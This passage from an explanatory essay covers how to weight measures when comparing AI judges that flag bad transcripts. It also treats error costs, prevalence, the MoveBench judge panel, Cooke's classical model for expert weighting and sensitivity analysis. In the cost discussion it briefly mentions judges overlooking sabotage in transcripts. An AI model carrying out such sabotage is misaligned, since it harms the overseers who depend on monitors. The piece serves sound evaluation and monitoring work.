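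The developer would do better to ask the experts whether they would prefer to catch 40 more bad transcripts or avoid 81 false alarms, since that is the actual choice. People can answer that without knowing what J is, and their answers imply a weight.

### The costs of errors

If someone can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the developer doesn't need a composite score. The developer can multiply the misses by that ratio, add the false alarms and choose the judge with the lowest total. On the 1,000 transcripts, the Cautious judge has 50 misses and 9 false alarms, and the Sensitive judge has 10 misses and 90 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, the totals are 259 for the Cautious judge, 140 for the Sensitive judge and 500 for the Constant judge.

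The Sensitive judge is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 81/40, or about two, times as bad as a false alarm. J weights a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, so choosing by J gives the right judge for anyone whose ratio is above about two. For someone who thinks a miss is 1.5 times as bad, the weighted error totals are 84 for the Cautious judge and 105 for the Sensitive one, so choosing by J gives the wrong judge.

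Both numbers change with the prevalence:

break-even cost of a miss = (difference in FPR / difference in TPR) × (1 − p) / p

For the Cautious and Sensitive judges, the first fraction is 0.09 / 0.40 = 0.225. If only 1% of transcripts are bad, the break-even point rises to 22 false alarms per miss, while J weights a miss as heavily as 99 false alarms. A developer who thinks a miss is as bad as ten false alarms should use the Sensitive judge at a prevalence of 10% and the Cautious judge at 1%, but J is higher for the Sensitive judge in both cases. The formula must use the prevalence in deployment, not in the test set.

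The relative harm of misses and false alarms is the most direct justification for a set of weights, and the one to use if it is known even roughly. A developer who is sure that a miss is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm needs no more precision to prefer the Sensitive judge at 10%. The main objection is that a single ratio treats all misses alike, although overlooking sabotage is much worse than overlooking a small exaggeration. False alarms also do more harm once reviewers have more flags than they can read. Finally, the developer who sets the ratio has to deal with the false alarms, while other people may suffer from the misses.

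### Fitting the weights to an outcome

Sometimes researchers can learn later which verdicts were right, for example when an investigation confirms or clears a flagged incident. They could then choose the weights that make the composite score best predict how well each judge did. This bases the weights on evidence rather than opinion, provided that the outcome is what the developer cares about and does not come from the same labels used to calculate the measures.

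Weights are hard to estimate from outcomes because each judge supplies only one value per measure, so a study of six judges has only six data points. With three judges, a linear formula with two measures and a constant can generally fit any outcomes perfectly, including random numbers. If investigators only look at flagged transcripts, the outcome data also leave out the problems that the judges missed.

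Weights for the judges in a panel can draw on more data, since every item they score is a data point. *MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as sports and health coaches. Three judge models score the open-ended replies, and the paper compares three sets of weights against scores that human experts had settled on.

| Basis for the weights | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | GPT-5.2 | Mean squared error |
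|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.0183 |
| Stability | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0177 |
| Closeness to the human scores | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.0228 |

(Oddly, the weights that *MoveBench* labels as closest to the human scores have the largest error.)

Li and colleagues chose the balanced weights over the set with the lowest error so that no judge would have more than 35% of the weight. They call this a trade-off in the panel's design and do not claim the weights are optimal.

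Choosing the balanced weights was sensible. After taking square roots, the typical error is 0.135 with the balanced weights and 0.133 with the stability weights. The comparison used only 30 questions, all answered by the same model, so this small difference could easily disappear or reverse with other questions. The stability weights would also have given one company's model 60% of the total weight in a benchmark where another of that company's models, Claude 4.6 Opus, came first. *MoveBench* does not use these weights for the worst failures. A reply scores zero if at least two of the three judges say it crosses a safety line.

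### Cooke's classical model

The most ambitious way to justify the weights is to start from a principle that any good score must satisfy and work out which formulas satisfy it. The best-developed example is Roger Cooke's classical model, which analysts use to weight human experts. It multiplies two measures of an expert, so it is itself a composite reliability score.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure. Experts estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as the share of children in Europe who will be unvaccinated in 2030. They also answer about ten test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 45% chance of falling between the low and middle values, a 45% chance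 of falling between the middle and high values, and a 5% chance of falling above the high value.

The calibration score measures how well the answers fit these percentages. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of the M true answers that fell in the four intervals, and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares, the analyst calculates:

misfit = 2M × sum of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were correct would get a misfit at least as large as the one observed by chance. If one of ten true answers falls below an expert's range, one above it and four in each middle interval, the score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. If three fall below, three above and two in each middle interval, the score is about 0.002.

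The information score rewards narrow ranges. It measures how far the expert's probabilities depart from an even spread over all plausible values. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.14. An expert's weight is then proportional to:

calibration × information, if calibration is at least α, and 0 otherwise

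An expert with a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55 gets a weight of 0.46, the product of the two. An overconfident expert with a calibration score of 0.002 and an information score of 1.14 gets a weight of 0.002, or zero if the calibration cutoff α is 0.05.

The calibration and information scores have the same exponent, but calibration nearly always decides the weights. According to *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022), information scores within a panel typically vary by a factor of less than 3, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Cooke intended this difference between nominal and effective weights, and chose a measure of information that changes slowly so that experts could not make up for poor calibration with narrow ranges.

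### What the scoring principle settles

The formula is based on the principle that experts should have no reason to misreport what they believe. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts can maximize their expected score only by stating their true beliefs. Cooke reports a proof that calibration times information has this property in the long run, as the number of test questions grows, provided that the formula includes a cut-off. The cut-off is probably needed because information has no upper limit, so without a cut-off, extremely narrow ranges could in theory outweigh very poor calibration.

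The proof rules out many formulas but does not single one out, and it requires a cut-off but does not determine its value. Analysts sometimes set the cut-off at 0.05 or 0.01. Sometimes they choose the value that gives the combined forecast its highest score, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Cooke compares the problem to engineering, where a bicycle obeys Newton's laws but nobody could deduce its design from them.

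An expert's honest probabilities can still be poor. Suppose an expert gives every toss of a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. A rule that scores each toss separately and adds the scores gives this expert the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. The classical model therefore scores the whole set of answers together.

The argument does not carry over directly to AI judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. Hanea and Nane note that the classical model has a version for yes-or-no questions, but that analysts have rarely used it and it needs many more test questions. Cooke's proof therefore does not support multiplying agreement by J. The approach could suit judges that state how likely an item is to be bad, especially if developers tune those judges to score well.

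The model also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane recommend test questions from the same field and in the same format. They also warn against reading much into small differences. In one example, two experts give identical ranges for ten questions, but one expert's middle value is exactly right on four of them. Because of how the formula counts those four answers, the more accurate expert's calibration score drops from 0.83 to 0.39.

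### The record of the classical model

Few composites have been tested as thoroughly as this one. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. For every possible 80/20 split of a study's test questions, they calculated each expert's weight from the 80% and scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20%. The weighted forecast had a higher average score than an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur less than one time in a thousand.

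The weights did less well on new questions than on the questions used to set them. The weighted forecast's score was 3.4 times the equally weighted forecast's on the original questions and 1.4 times on new ones (geometric means over the studies). The advantage on new questions came entirely from narrower ranges, which made the weighted forecasts about twice as informative. Their calibration score was only about three quarters of the equally weighted forecasts' score.

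This makes the result depend on the composite itself. Someone who cared only about calibration would have preferred equal weights. In a study with ten test questions, the 20% is also only two questions, too few to reliably reveal poor calibration. Colson and Cooke reply that this affects both forecasts equally, but it brings the two calibration scores closer together without changing the difference in information, which favours the narrower forecast. With half of the questions held back, the weighted forecast still won in 22 of 33 studies, a weaker result. Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time.

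Evidence from a measure that isn't used to set the weights is therefore valuable. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues of 62 studies, in which the weighted forecast's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted forecast's median in 74% of comparisons. The analysis made 75 million comparisons, but it used the same few hundred questions many times.

Critics who left out one question at a time got less favourable results for the classical model. Clemen found that it beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke object that Lin and Cheng's scores do not match those from the standard software, and that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights.

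They illustrate the bias with two experts, one who says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and one who says 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts have done equally well, and their average forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the weighted forecast for tails falls to 32% when the toss to be predicted is a tail. Leaving out each of the ten tosses in turn makes the weighted forecast look about 100 times worse than it did with all the data.

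The objection is only partly convincing. An exact tie is an especially bad case for the weighted forecast, but averaged over many sets of ten tosses, the method fairly estimates how well weights from nine tosses predict a tenth. A weighting scheme that swings from 1:1 to 4:1 because of one toss also has a real weakness, and weights for AI judges based on ten labelled items would share it.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied the classical model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that performance weights can improve on equal weights but are not guaranteed to, and that decision-makers must judge whether the extra work is worthwhile. Equal weights need no test questions and let individual errors cancel out, but they can produce ranges too wide to be useful.

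Before weighting evaluators, an analyst can check whether they really differ in performance. Cooke describes a test that randomly reassigns the answers to each question among the experts, repeats this 1,000 times, and compares the spread of scores in the scrambled panels with the spread in the real one. If the real experts differ no more than the scrambled ones, their apparent differences are probably noise, and so are any weights based on them. Across 58 studies, the real differences were generally larger, but Cooke estimates that a fifth to a quarter of the studies might have no real difference between experts. The same test would work for a panel of AI judges that had all scored the same items.

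### Testing how much the weights matter

None of these justifications determines exact weights, so the developer also needs to know whether other reasonable weights would change the decision. A sensitivity analysis tests this by varying the weights to find where the ranking changes.

*A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni, 2026) describes a composite score for software that sorts papers by author when several authors share a name. Such software can lump two people's papers together or split one person's papers into several groups, and the researchers consider lumping worse because it is harder to undo. Their composite gives 30% of the weight to the accuracy of pairs of papers, 50% to the accuracy of individual papers and 20% to a structural score based on how many groups mix authors or split them.

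They compared three invented results for 35 papers. Result A never lumps authors together but sometimes splits them. Result C lumps authors under two of the five names, and result B lumps them under four. The researchers then raised the structural weight in steps and kept the other two weights in the same proportion:

| Structural weight | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.617 |
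| 0.2 (the chosen weight) | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.717 |

A led until the structural weight reached about 0.59, when C overtook it. With the structural weight held at 0.2, shifting the balance between the other two measures never changed the order.

The analysis also found that the flip occurs because the structural score penalizes lumping and splitting equally, although the researchers consider lumping worse. The more weight the structural score gets, the less the composite reflects their view. Cappelli and colleagues therefore tell users to check lumping before using the composite. At the chosen weights, C scores only 0.023 below A, although on average 17% of the papers grouped with any given paper in C belong to someone else.

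The stable range applies only to these three results, which the researchers made up to show particular errors. If two results had closer scores, a much smaller change in the weights could reverse their ranking. The researchers also had no held-out data to test whether the composite picks the software that works best in practice.

For the imaginary judges, a similar analysis should vary the prevalence as well as the weight. On the raw values of both measures, the Cautious judge overtakes the Sensitive one when the weight on agreement exceeds 0.78 at a prevalence of 1%, or 0.88 at 10%. Above a prevalence of about 18%, the Sensitive judge scores higher on both measures, so no weight can change the order. A developer who expects a prevalence between 1% and 10% and would never give agreement a weight above 0.70 doesn't need to settle on an exact weight, because the Sensitive judge ranks first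 throughout that range.

To test whether the weights are good, which varying them cannot show, a developer can divide the labelled items in two, choose the weights and the judge on one half, and measure the harm from that judge's errors on the other half. The developer should also test the judge that equal weights would have picked. If the fitted weights do no better on the held-out half, equal weights are easier to defend because they are simpler. Colson and Cooke suggest a similar rule for experts, since in some of their studies performance weights did better than equal weights on the original questions but worse on new ones.

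It also helps to commit to the rule for choosing weights in advance. Hemming and colleagues explain that in the classical model, experts or decision-makers usually agree before the study to use whichever combination scores highest on the test questions. A developer who chooses the weights after seeing the judges' results can nearly always find a reasonable-looking set that favours their preferred judge, as the four scales for the Cautious and Sensitive judges show.
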